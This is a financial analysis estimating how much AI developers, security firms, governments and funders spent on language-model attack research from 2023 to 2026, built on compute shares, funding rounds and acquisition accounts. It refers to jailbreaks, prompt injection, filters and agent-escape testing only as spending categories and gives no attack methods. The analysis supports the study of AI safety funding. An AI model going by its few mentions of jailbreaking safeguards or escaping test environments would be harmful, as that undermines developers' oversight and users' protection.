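The attack share is a guess. Even Anthropic's finance department would have trouble calculating it, because the same people attack models, defend them and measure the results. For example, a researcher might find a new jailbreak on Monday, use it on Wednesday to train a filter, and add it on Friday to the tests every new model must pass. By the boundaries in the first section, Monday's work is attack research, Wednesday's is defence and Friday's is mostly routine testing. The company pays one salary for all three and has no business reason to ask the researcher to record the hours separately.

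Accountants call these *joint costs*, meaning costs that a business incurs once for several products. Any way of dividing them is a convention. One could divide the researcher's salary by time, which assigns a fifth of it to attack research, or by purpose, which might assign none of it because the company wanted the filter.

Computing has the same problem. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to separate research that makes models more capable from everything else, so that companies could agree to limit it. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a classification to capture what an activity really contributes. They also wanted rules that would still work if companies relabelled their projects to get around them. They suggested counting doubtful work as capabilities research, and noted that dropping the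 exemption for narrow safety work would make disputes easier to settle. This approach may suit a limit on AI development, but it would make spending on attack research even harder to identify.

Anthropic's newer filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, add about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, according to a blog post summarising Anthropic's results (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). If Anthropic had used them on all of its customers' requests in 2025, the cost would have been about $27 million (calculated), slightly more than the central estimate for attack computing. Running a finished filter isn't research, because it produces no new knowledge about attacks, so this cost belongs in the wide boundary.

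Attacking the same filters was cheap by comparison. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak. That is roughly one person's working year, or $600,000 at the rate above (calculated).

Safeguards can also cost developers sales. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion (calculated), Sacra reports. Enforcing the rules against all of them could cost the company far more in lost sales than it spends on finding attacks, but lost sales aren't research spending.

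Automation is making spending on attack research harder to trace. In October 2026, Anthropic met a goal it had set for automated red teaming, in which models rather than people search for attacks. A developer that pays 40 outsiders $25,000 each for new jailbreaks will probably announce the $1 million, partly to attract more participants. If it then spends $1 million on chips for a model that finds the same jailbreaks, that spending will be hidden in a computing bill of several billion dollars. An analyst who tracked only bounties would wrongly conclude that the company had stopped looking for attacks.

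### OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China

No other large developer has published a safety share like Anthropic's, so the estimate expresses each one as a multiple of Anthropic.

**OpenAI's** spending can be roughly calculated from public data. Research computing was 42% of Anthropic's costs in Epoch's breakdown, and the same share of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs would be about $14 billion. The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to safety is unknown. The central case uses 3% instead of 6% because Anthropic chose to publish its share, and a company with a lower share has less reason to do so. If a tenth of that safety computing went to attack research, and staff cost the same $12 million as at Anthropic, the total would be $55 million, or 1.5 times the Anthropic figure. With a safety share of 6% and the high attack share, it would be about 2.5 times the Anthropic figure (all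 calculated).

**Google, Meta and Microsoft** publish their total research and development expense, but these totals are too broad to show how much went to attack research. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $49 billion for 2024, which included work on search, phones and self-driving cars as well as language models. If Google spent as much on attack research as Anthropic did in 2025, that would be less than 0.1% of Alphabet's total (calculated). In the central estimate, Google spent the same amount as Anthropic, because it also trains leading models and runs its own red teams, and Meta and Microsoft each spent half as much. These multiples are judgements with almost no financial evidence behind them.

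Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have unusually good records. Both sold shares to the public in January 2026, and Epoch used their listing documents to separate research computing from other costs. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, which was 45% of its costs. Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of that year, which was 59% of its costs. At those rates, the two companies would have spent about $555 million in total over the full year (calculated).

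Anthropic's safety share of 6% is probably too high for MiniMax and Z.ai. Kahn reports that in Gray Swan's first contest in 2024, attackers often jailbroke downloadable models from Chinese companies within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. That suggests the Chinese companies had put less effort into safeguards, though it is weak evidence of what they did later. Assuming a safety share of 3% and an attack share of 10%, MiniMax and Z.ai spent about $1.7 million on computing for attack research (calculated).

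Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek don't publish comparable figures for their language models. The estimate assumes that all Chinese developers together spent a quarter as much as Anthropic, or about $9 million in 2025 (calculated), and that all remaining developers, including xAI, Amazon and Mistral, together spent the same amount.

| Developer, as a multiple of Anthropic | Low | Central | High |
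|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Google | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Meta | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chinese developers combined | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All others combined | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 9 |

For 2025, the central multiple implies 100 full-time attack researchers across the industry, and the high multiple implies 540 (both calculated). The central figure seems reasonable, perhaps a little low. The high figure is hard to believe because Fredrikson of Gray Swan describes the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models as shrinking.

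### Should developers publish the figure?

One reason developers disclose so little about this spending is that accounting rules don't require more. Companies must disclose what is *material*, meaning what a reasonable investor would find important, and they make that judgement themselves. Attack research made up about 0.3% of Anthropic's costs in 2025 on the central estimate (calculated). Much larger sums also go unmentioned. CoreWeave, which rents out computing, announced a deal with Anthropic that the press valued at $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings with the US financial regulator.

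A published share can also mislead, as Anthropic itself cautioned about the 6%. A company that trains more models can report a lower safety share even if it hires more safety researchers. Rivals could use a detailed breakdown to learn how a company divides its chips, which few companies would volunteer.

Investors may also influence the figures a company reports. The AI commentator Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, so as to sound like a normal company. If so, a prospectus is unlikely to include a large figure for safety spending. In a report for the general public, a company might instead be tempted to count as much as possible.

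*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. Lifland's aim is to let companies prove that they have slowed down, since a promise to limit research is worth little if nobody can see how they use their chips. Audited reports would also improve estimates of safety spending.

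*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of such a disclosure for a hypothetical company. Making models more capable takes 64% of the company's computing, serving customers 19%, filters 4% and all other research 4%. Listing filters separately would remove one of the largest errors in estimates like this one, because the cost of running them could no longer be mistaken for research spending. But the 4% for other research would still combine attacks with alignment and everything else.

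Anthropic has gone further than its rivals and plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check measurements like the 6%. Anthropic (2026) also promised "an honest accounting of our work" in the foreword to its Public Benefit Report. Even one line giving the number of staff who worked on attack research and the computing they used would be better evidence than anything in the worked example. It would take little work to produce and would be unlikely to help an attacker.

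### The estimate by year

The estimate repeats the worked example for each year, with these additional assumptions:

- Anthropic's computing bill grew by about 47% a quarter between the first and third quarters of 2025. Running that growth backwards gives $0.3 billion for 2023 and $1.6 billion for 2024.
- Serving customers cost 60 cents for each dollar of revenue in 2023 and 2024, as it did in Epoch's figures for 2025. The rest of the computing was for research.
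- In October and November 2026, Anthropic spent at the same rate as in the third quarter, which brings its bill for eleven months to $25.4 billion. Half of this was for research in the central case, a third in the low case and 60% in the high case. The share was about 60% in 2025, but revenue has since grown much faster than computing, so customers probably use more of the chips.
- Anthropic had 10, 25 or 40 safety staff in 2023, as McAleese guessed. The numbers rise to 30, 75 or 110 in 2024 and 200, 300 or 500 in 2026.
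- The other developers' multiples fall by a quarter in 2026. Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months was more than four times that of a year earlier, and its rivals' bills probably grew less.

The central case works out as follows, and every figure in it except the $4.1 billion is calculated or assumed:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing, $ billion | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 12.7 |
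| Anthropic's attack research, $ million | 3 | 12 | 37 | 93 |
| Multiple for all developers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| In-house total, $ million | 17 | 62 | 183 | 371 |
| Payments to outsiders, $ million | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The 2023 figure looks high compared with McAleese's $32 million for the entire safety teams of four companies, even after accounting for the computing and extra companies it includes. But OpenAI and Google were much larger than Anthropic that year, which would make a multiple of five too low.

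The doubling in 2026 is even less reliable. It comes almost entirely from Anthropic's computing bill, and part of the increase in that bill reflects the high price of short-term computing rather than greater use by researchers. If computing for attack research had grown only as fast as the staff since 2025, the in-house total for 2026 would be about $200 million instead of $371 million (calculated). The attack share affects the total about as much. In 2025, each additional percentage point adds $18 million (calculated).

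For the middle boundary, the estimate assumes developers spend twice as much on defence research as on attack research, because they have to build the safeguards that outsiders only test. It excludes the cost of running filters. The high column combines every high assumption, so the true total is probably well below it. All figures are calculated, rounded, and in millions of nominal dollars.

| Year | Low | Central | High | Middle boundary, central |
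|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 17 | 76 | 50 |
| 2024 | 11 | 63 | 260 | 190 |
| 2025 | 32 | 190 | 770 | 550 |
| 2026 to date | 55 | 370 | 1,700 | 1,100 |

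## How much money went into companies that sell red teaming?

Eight companies that sell red teaming or protection against attacks on language models raised $583 million between 2023 and 2026 (calculated). They and similar firms probably spent about $19 million on attack research in 2025 (calculated), close to the estimate for governments that year. This is far less than the amount raised because companies spend investors' money over several years, much of it on sales and ordinary software, and because just over half of the $583 million went to companies that mainly sell protection.

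### The funding rounds

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors. The list below classifies each company by whether it mainly attacks models, mainly sells protection, or does a good deal of both. The amounts up to 2025 are those the companies announced.

| Company | Date | $ million | What it sells | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | June 2023 | 23 | Attack tests and filters for companies' AI systems | Both |
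| Protect AI | July 2023 | 35 | Security scanning of models and AI software | Protection |
| HiddenLayer | September 2023 | 50 | Detection of attacks on models | Protection |
| Lakera | October 2023 | 10 | Filters and pre-release attack tests | Both |
| Lakera | July 2024 | 20 | As above | Both |
| Protect AI | August 2024 | 60 | As above | Protection |
| Irregular | September 2025 | 80 | Tests of leading models in simulated networks | Attacks |
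| WitnessAI | Early 2026 | 58 | Monitoring of how a company's staff and agents use AI | Protection |
| AIM Intelligence | Early 2026 | 7 | Red teaming | Attacks |
| Alice | August 2026 | 140 | Attack tests for AI developers, protection for other companies | Both |
| HiddenLayer | September 2026 | 100 | Protection for AI agents while they run | Protection |

Companies that mainly sell protection raised 52% of the money, and those that mainly attack models raised 15% (calculated). Irregular raised $80 million of the second group's $87 million in a single round. Much of Irregular's work is measuring how well models can hack other systems, which isn't attack research.

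Gray Swan and Haize Labs, a start-up that automates attacks on models, also belong in the "Attacks" group. The list has no confirmed funding amounts for them, so the estimate at the end of this section includes an allowance for both.

The two newest rounds are the largest. HiddenLayer plans to spend its $100 million on protecting agents that write code, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026). Investors funded a product that stops attacks, though the company's researchers may well find new ones while developing it.

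Alice, formerly called ActiveFence, is harder to classify. It spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet, according to *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026). Its researchers now attack models before release, looking for jailbreaks, prompt injections and behaviour the developer didn't intend. Other companies use its products after release to enforce their own rules and run simulated attacks.

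Press reports put Alice's valuation at anywhere from $700 million to almost $1 billion. The difference is more than twice what Alice raised, but it doesn't affect how much the company can spend, because a valuation is the price of all the shares and Alice sold only a minority of them in this round.

A wider survey of AI safety fundraising found more money, but very little of it for red teaming. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counted $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. The 2026 total includes $150 million for LMArena, which ranks AI models, and $150 million for Goodfire, which studies how models work inside. Sorting that year's nine rounds into the survey's categories puts only AIM Intelligence's $7 million under red teaming, or 1.6% of the 2026 total (calculated).

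The survey found one red teaming round in 2024 and four in 2025. New Market Pitch argues that investors often see red teaming as one feature of a larger product rather than a business of its own. The acquisitions since 2024 suggest that large security companies see it the same way.

### The acquisitions

Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, a post from a market research firm, lists eight purchases of AI security start-ups over 18 months. The prices add up to about $2.6 billion (calculated), but several are estimates. For the four companies closest to red teaming, the buyers' own figures are sometimes much lower (all in millions of dollars):

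| Company bought | Buyer | Forrester's price | Buyer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 650 | 634.5 |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | about 500 | No separate figure |
| Lakera | Check Point | about 300 | about 190, net of cash |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | 180 | 180 |

Lakera has the widest known gap between the price reported in the press and the amount the buyer disclosed. Check Point gave no price when it announced the purchase in September 2025, and press reports put it at $300 million, as in Ynet's *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*. Five months later, Check Point (2026) reported having paid about $190 million in cash, after subtracting the cash that Lakera held. That subtraction explains some of the $110 million difference, but probably not all of it, because Lakera's two listed funding rounds raised only $30 million.

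Cisco's accounts also cast doubt on the price of Robust Intelligence. *Goodwill* is the part of a purchase price that the buyer can't assign to anything specific, such as software or customer contracts. Cisco (2025) reported goodwill of $58,660 million in July 2024 and $58,719 million in January 2025, a rise of only $59 million. The acquisitions Cisco completed in the quarter to October 2024 cost $225 million in total.

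If the Robust Intelligence deal closed in that quarter, its price was less than half the usual estimate. The estimate might still be right if it includes retention payments, which Cisco promises to some employees of the companies it buys and records as wages instead of as part of the price.

In most of the other deals, the buyers wanted defensive products. CrowdStrike bought Pangea for $260 million to detect attacks on AI systems, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security for about $250 million to monitor how companies use AI. Forrester also lists Cato Networks' purchase of Aim Security for $300 million to $350 million and Tenable's purchase of Apex Security for about $105 million.

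In 2026, Check Point bought three companies for about $150 million, including $85 million for Cyclops, according to press reports cited by SecurityWeek. That leaves about $65 million for Cyata and Rotate together. Of the three, only Cyata, which finds and controls AI agents inside a company, is clearly an AI security business. The same year, Palo Alto Networks bought Koi, whose product protects agents and the tools they use, according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Koi, adds AI agent endpoint security*.

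### How little of a price measures research

Protect AI is the best case for testing what an acquisition price measures, because the buyer published a breakdown. In its annual report, Palo Alto Networks (2025) divided the $634.5 million as follows (percentages calculated):

| Part of the price | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 515.8 | 81% |
| Developed technology | 70.0 | 11% |
| Cash that Protect AI held | 50.5 | 8% |
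| Other items, net | −1.8 | 0% |

Palo Alto Networks attributes the goodwill mainly to Protect AI's staff and to the benefits of combining the two companies' products. Only the $70 million paid for existing technology. Red teaming is one of five functions in Prisma AIRS, the Palo Alto Networks product that absorbed Protect AI's technology. The others are scanning models, checking their settings, protecting them in use and securing agents. If the $70 million is divided equally among the five functions, red teaming was worth $14 million, or 2% of the price (calculated).

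Even that $14 million doesn't measure research spending, because Palo Alto Networks values technology by estimating the income it will bring in and what it would cost to recreate. The value could therefore be much higher than the cost of the research if a cheap discovery has many potential customers, or zero if expensive research failed.

Technology was also a low share of the price in the same buyer's acquisitions outside AI: 14% for Cider Security, 18% for Dig Security and 29% for Talon (all calculated). F5's accounts are less precise but fit the pattern. F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI and expected to complete the purchase by the end of September 2025. In the three months to that date, F5's goodwill rose by $120 million (calculated), equal to two thirds of the price, but F5 doesn't assign the increase to individual deals.

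An acquisition pays for some future work. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's employees $106.5 million in share awards. Of this, $27.1 million was for work they had already done and counts towards the purchase price. The other $79.4 million (calculated) is pay for future years. Some of it will go to people who attack models, and that part belongs in those years' spending. Almost all the rest of the acquisition money went to Protect AI's former owners, who can spend it on anything.

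### From a funding round to attack research

Money from a funding round does reach the company, but research gets only part of it. Alice's $140 million shows the conversion in three steps, all of them calculated:

1. **Spread the money over time.** If Alice spends it evenly over three years, it spends $46.7 million a year.
2. **Keep the research.** A growing company also pays for sales staff, customer support, offices and lawyers. If 40% goes to research and development, that is $18.7 million a year.
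3. **Apply the attack share.** Alice sells both testing and protection, and some of its testing is routine. If a quarter of the research is about new attacks, attack research receives $4.7 million a year.

The estimate for attack research is therefore $14 million over three years, or 10% of the $140 million announced. Each step in the estimate relies on a judgement. If Alice spent the money in two years instead of three, the yearly figure would rise to $7 million, but the total would not change. With a research share of 25% and an attack share of 10%, the total would be $3.5 million (all calculated).

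The number of researchers gives a second estimate. Alice's research lab has more than 150 specialists, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Alice Raised $140 Million Led by Apax Digital* (2026). If each costs $200,000 a year, 150 specialists cost $30 million a year, and a quarter of that is $7.5 million (both calculated). This is 1.6 times the estimate from the funding round.

The second estimate is higher partly because customers also pay for the lab. Calculations based only on funding rounds miss research that a company funds from its sales, and they miss more as the company grows. The staff figure may be too high, since some of the 150 specialists may study online extremism or fraud and never attack a model.

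### Revenue from red teaming

Alice (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $100 million in its announcement of the round. *Annual recurring revenue* is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nothing changed. It isn't the same as money received, and outsiders can't check the figure against Alice's accounts because the company is private. HedgeCo.Net advised readers to ignore the figure because it came only from the company.

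It also doesn't show how much comes from red teaming. Quasa's *Alice Raises $140M as Reported ARR Nears $100M* (2026) reports that Alice's AI business grew by more than 500% in two years, but Alice didn't publish the starting figure. Growth of 500% could take a business from $2 million to $12 million or from $12 million to $72 million.

Large security companies publish audited accounts, but these don't list red teaming separately. Palo Alto Networks had $2.59 billion of revenue in the quarter to January 2026. *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2* (Eberly) gives only one figure for Prisma AIRS, its number of customers, which had more than tripled in three months to over 100. By the summer, the company described its results under three broad headings, one of which combined network security with AI security.

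One reason companies don't publish their red teaming revenue is that they sell red teaming bundled with other products. A customer that subscribes to Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS may use the red teaming tool every day or never open it. Accounting rules require companies to divide the price of some bundles between their parts, so Palo Alto Networks may have an internal figure, but it doesn't have to publish one. The sums may also be too small to interest investors. F5, for example, expected CalypsoAI to make no material difference to its revenue or profit.

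Data-labelling companies, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, pay people to write and grade the examples that developers use to train models. The same people can write jailbreak attempts. A developer might pay for 10,000 prompts under one contract, of which 500 are attacks. If the developer wants those 500 to train a filter, their cost counts as spending on defence, even if a few happen to reveal a new jailbreak.

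*Bug bounty platforms*, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, run reward programmes for other companies, mostly for ordinary software faults. When an AI developer pays a $25,000 bounty through a platform, the person who found the jailbreak gets the reward and the platform earns a fee for running the programme. The developers' total already includes that reward, so adding the platform's payouts would count it twice.

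### Why market forecasts disagree

Market research firms sell forecasts that seem to fill these gaps. Their figures can differ widely even when nobody has made an arithmetical mistake.

Estimates usually depend most on how the market is defined. New Market Pitch's data for early 2026 could support a figure of $439 million for AI safety or $7 million for red teaming, a 63-fold difference (calculated). A firm that sells reports to investors also has some reason to present a market as large and growing, and few buyers will ask it to justify every company on the list.

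Forecasts magnify the disagreement. Suppose one vendor estimates that the red teaming market was worth $100 million in 2025 and will grow by 25% a year, while another includes protection products and estimates $500 million and 40%. These invented figures give forecasts for 2030 of about $305 million and $2.7 billion, so the larger estimate grows from five times the smaller to almost nine times.

Vendors also measure different things. Some count what customers pay, some count what investors put in, and some estimate what customers would pay if every company that needed the product bought it. None of these amounts is research spending. A forecast could help estimate spending within the wide boundary, which includes commercial security, but only if the vendor published the companies it included and the revenue it assumed for each.

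### Is commercial testing research?

Testing that a company sells can still qualify as research. Alice looks for behaviour that a model's developer didn't intend, so nobody can know in advance what its researchers will find. Kahn reports that Gray Swan also attacks its own simulated environments to check that an agent can't escape from them. Gray Swan invites the best contestants from its public contests to work on tests for paying customers. If they find one new jailbreak in a contest and another while working for a customer, it would be odd to call only the first one research.

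Lakera runs Gandalf, a platform where people try to trick a model. Ynet reports that Gandalf has collected more than 80 million pieces of attack data, which Lakera used both to study weaknesses in AI systems and to provide a service to large companies. An estimate that excluded everything commercial would therefore leave out one of the largest collections of attacks.

Most customers pay to find out whether their own system is safe enough, not to discover new kinds of attack. A bank about to launch a chatbot may be able to find this out with a standard list of attacks. Prisma AIRS includes automated red teaming that companies in retail, finance and manufacturing can use on their own systems. A company that runs it after many others have will learn something about its own chatbot, but probably nothing new about how language models fail.

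Secrecy is another objection. Alice's chief executive declined to name the models the company had tested, citing confidentiality, and Gray Swan's private contests are also confidential. The OECD's rules allow unpublished research but require that others be able to use or reproduce the results, so a report that goes to one customer and is then forgotten would not qualify. The work would probably qualify if the testing company added the new attack to its own library, because its staff could use it on the next model.

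As with developers' pre-release tests, the search for new attacks counts as research, but repeated runs of existing ones don't. In an invented example, a company spends $400,000 developing a new set of attacks, then $12,000 running them for each customer. With 50 customers, the total cost is $1 million and research is 40% of it. With 200 customers, the total is $2.8 million and research is 14%. The company did the same research in both cases, so multiplying its revenue by a fixed share would wrongly suggest that research grew with sales.

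### The estimate by year

For companies other than Alice, the estimate starts from the funding rounds in the table and uses these shares:

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research as a share of spending | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Attack share of research, companies that mainly attack models | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Attack share, companies that do both | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Attack share, companies that mainly sell protection | 0% | 5% | 20% |

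All of these are judgements. The calculation makes four further assumptions:

- **Timing.** Companies spend a sixth of a round in the year they raise it, a third in each of the next two years and a sixth in the year after that. This treats every round as if it closed in the middle of the year. For 2026, the estimate counts eleven months.
- **Acquired companies.** Buyers keep the research going at the same rate. Check Point planned to make Lakera's Zurich headquarters its global centre for AI security research, which gives this some support.
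- **Alice.** The estimate uses the cost of its lab instead of its funding round, with attack shares of 10%, 25% and 50%. Each specialist costs $200,000 in the low and central cases and $300,000 in the high case. For earlier years, it reduces the 2026 figure in line with the sixfold growth of Alice's AI business over two years.
- **Everything missing from the list.** The central case adds twice the amount from the funding rounds. One half of this allowance is for research that the listed companies paid for out of sales, and the other is for Gray Swan, Haize Labs, data-labelling companies and others. The low case adds nothing, and the high case adds four times the amount.

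The central case works out as follows, in millions of dollars (all calculated):

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's research lab | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Other listed companies, from funding rounds | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Allowance for sales-funded research and missing companies | 1.7 | 4.4 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Total | 3.0 | 7.9 | 19.3 | 28.9 |

The allowance makes up more than half of the 2025 total, so the growth over time is better supported than the amounts themselves. Reducing Irregular's attack share from 50% to 25%, which might be fairer given its work on hacking ability, would lower the 2026 total from $29 million to about $22 million, because the allowance would shrink as well. The large funding rounds of August and September 2026 add little to the total so far, since the companies will spend most of that money after November.

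AI developers paid for some of this research, so adding these figures to the developers' own spending would count part of it twice. The middle boundary assumes that the companies spend three times as much on defence research as on attack research, because they mostly sell protection. All figures are calculated, rounded, and in millions of nominal dollars.

| Year | Low | Central | High | Middle boundary, central |
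|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.3 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 2024 | 0.9 | 8 | 48 | 31 |
| 2025 | 2.5 | 19 | 100 | 77 |
| 2026 to date | 5 | 29 | 150 | 120 |

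## What total results when the sums are combined?

Spending on language model attack research came to about $760 million between January 2023 and November 2026 (calculated). AI developers' own staff and computing make up about four fifths of that. The low and high totals are $115 million and $3.4 billion, so the central figure is only a rough estimate.

### From four tables to one count

Three of the four yearly tables sort money by who paid, and the fourth estimates what security companies spent. A performer-based count sorts all of it by who did the work. The formula for each year is:

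Total = (E₁ × s₁) + (E₂ × s₂) + … + (Eₙ × sₙ)

E is one organisation's spending in a given year, and s is the share of it that went to attack research. For Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, E is about $87 million and s is 6.1%, which gives $5.3 million. Nobody has either number for most universities, so the estimate replaces E × s with the grant money they probably spent on attack research that year.

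Regrouping the central estimates by performer gives these totals, in millions of dollars (all calculated):

| Who did the work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' own staff and computing | 16 | 60 | 178 | 364 | 618 |
| Security companies | 3 | 8 | 19 | 29 | 59 |
| Universities, nonprofits and contractors | 7 | 14 | 17 | 19 | 57 |
| Government institutes | 1 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 26 |
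| Winners of bounties and contests | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 89 | 225 | 422 | 763 |

### Following one payment

These totals are slightly lower than the sum of the four tables because some payments appear in more than one table. Two invented examples show how that happens.

Suppose a developer pays a red teaming firm $1 million to run a private contest. The firm spends $500,000 on its own staff and computing, pays contestants $300,000 in prizes and keeps $200,000 as profit. Adding the developer's $1 million payment, the firm's $800,000 in costs and the contestants' $300,000 in prizes gives $2.1 million, but the work cost $800,000, made up of the firm's own $500,000 and the $300,000 in prizes.

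In the other example, a foundation gives $1 million to a regranting fund, which passes donors' money on to researchers. The fund gives a university $950,000, and the university spends $800,000 of it on attack research that year. The three sums add up to $2.75 million, but only the $800,000 belongs in the count.

Real funds overlap in the same way. The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and gave about $4.3 million to AI safety. Adding both funders' giving in full could count up to $3.1 million twice.

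A careless total can go wrong by much more than that. Suppose someone added these headline figures:

- $2,418 million from Manifund's list of funders for 2025 and 2026
- $480 million for the British institute
- $583 million from security companies' funding rounds
- $2,600 million from acquisitions of AI security start-ups
- $20 million from the two industry grant funds

Combining the sums would give $6.1 billion (calculated), eight times the central estimate. Most of that money was for other subjects or later years, or went to the former owners of companies. Double counting explains little of the gap.

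The four tables, which already leave out such money, add up to $778 million. Removing transfers takes off another $15 million (both calculated), in two parts:

- **Work for customers already in the count, $14.8 million.** AI developers and government institutes buy tests from security companies. The estimate assumes that these purchases paid for a quarter of the companies' attack research, and takes the whole amount off the developers' figure. The overheads in that figure probably include such contracts.
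- **FAR.AI, $0.2 million.** Some of the Frontier Model Forum's money appears both in FAR.AI's funding and in the developers' payments to outsiders. The estimate assumes an overlap of $100,000 a year in 2025 and 2026.

The quarter is a judgement, but it has little effect on the total. If customers already in the count had paid for all of the security companies' attack research, the total would still be $719 million (calculated). Double counting is a small problem here because AI developers spend most of the money internally.

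Double counting is harder to rule out for joint projects. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* presents data from an attack competition that a speaker's team ran with Gray Swan. Partners in such a contest might each report its full cost, or one might pay the other and both record the payment, and only their contract would show which happened.

### How the boundary changes the total

The low, central and high columns below use the narrow boundary. The low column excludes half of the security companies' spending, counting it as transfers, and the high column includes all of it. All figures are calculated, rounded, and in millions of nominal dollars.

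| Year | Low | Central | High | Middle boundary, central | Wide boundary, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 27 | 120 | 74 | 120 |
| 2024 | 13 | 89 | 370 | 250 | 390 |
| 2025 | 37 | 225 | 940 | 650 | 1,000 |
| 2026 to date | 62 | 420 | 1,900 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Whole period | 115 | 760 | 3,400 | 2,200 | 3,600 |

Adding defence research almost triples the total. The middle column assumes that defences cost as much as attacks in grant-funded work, twice as much at AI developers, and three times as much at security companies.

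Counts of published papers provide a rough check on those multiples. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 to one. In a second group of surveys, the ratio of attack to defence papers averaged 2.15 to one. If every paper cost the same, defence research would cost less than attack research, and the middle figure for universities would be 1.5 to 1.8 times the narrow one instead of double (calculated).

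A defence paper probably costs more than an attack paper. As Zhang points out, an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks on many models without making the models less useful. Companies also keep many of their protections secret, so their papers understate their defence work. Doubling therefore seems fair for universities, and the higher multiples for companies are plausible but untested.

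The wide boundary adds three more costs. In 2025 they were (all calculated):

- **Routine tests by AI developers, $92 million.** This assumes that repeating known attacks costs half as much as looking for new ones.
- **Running filters, $135 million.** This applies Anthropic's 1% of the computing used to serve customers, then scales the result to the other developers.
- **The rest of the security companies' spending, $121 million.** This covers sales, support and ordinary software. It triples what the listed companies spent from their funding rounds, to allow for sales revenue and missing companies, then removes a quarter for transfers.

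The wide column is the least reliable because it depends heavily on how many people use chatbots and omits AI protection products made by large security companies, which don't report what those products cost them. In 2026, filters alone add about $510 million (calculated), because Anthropic spent far more on serving customers than it had the year before.

### Which assumption moves the total most?

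The table below changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest at their central values. The starting total is $763 million, and the results are in millions of dollars for the whole period (all calculated).

| Assumption and its central value | Lower value | Total | Higher value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack share of safety work at AI developers, 10% | 5% | 450 | 20% | 1,400 |
| All developers as a multiple of Anthropic, 5 | 2 | 400 | 9 | 1,250 |
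| Safety work's share of research computing, 6% | 3% | 525 | 12% | 1,240 |
| Research share of Anthropic's computing in 2026, one half | one third | 660 | 60% | 820 |
| US federal contracts and grants, $7.1 million a year | $0.25 million | 740 | $28 million | 830 |
| Attack share at government institutes, 6.1% | 1.8% | 745 | 12.9% | 790 |
| Allowance for sales-funded research and missing security companies, twice the amount from funding rounds | none | 740 | four times | 790 |
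| FAR.AI's own attack share, 25% | 11% | 761 | 50% | 767 |

The developers' attack share affects the combined total most, and the next two assumptions also concern developers. Together, these three assumptions affect it far more than everything else in the table. Classifying grants one by one took up much of the work on the philanthropic estimate but has almost no effect on the combined total. Doubling the philanthropic total would add only $18 million, or about 2% (calculated).

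The ranking would be different for research outside AI developers alone. The central total for that research is $145 million, and raising the American allowance to its high value would increase it by about half (both figures are calculated). The budgets of DARPA and the National Science Foundation would therefore be the best place to look first.

### Why multiplying shares widens the range

The high total is 29 times the low one (calculated). Each assumption looks fairly modest alone, but the estimate for developers multiplies several together. Excluding staff costs, that estimate is Anthropic's research computing multiplied by the safety share, the attack share, and the multiple for all developers.

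Each of the last three assumptions could be half or twice its central value. If all three are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as an eighth of the estimate or as high as eight times it, a range that spans a factor of 64.

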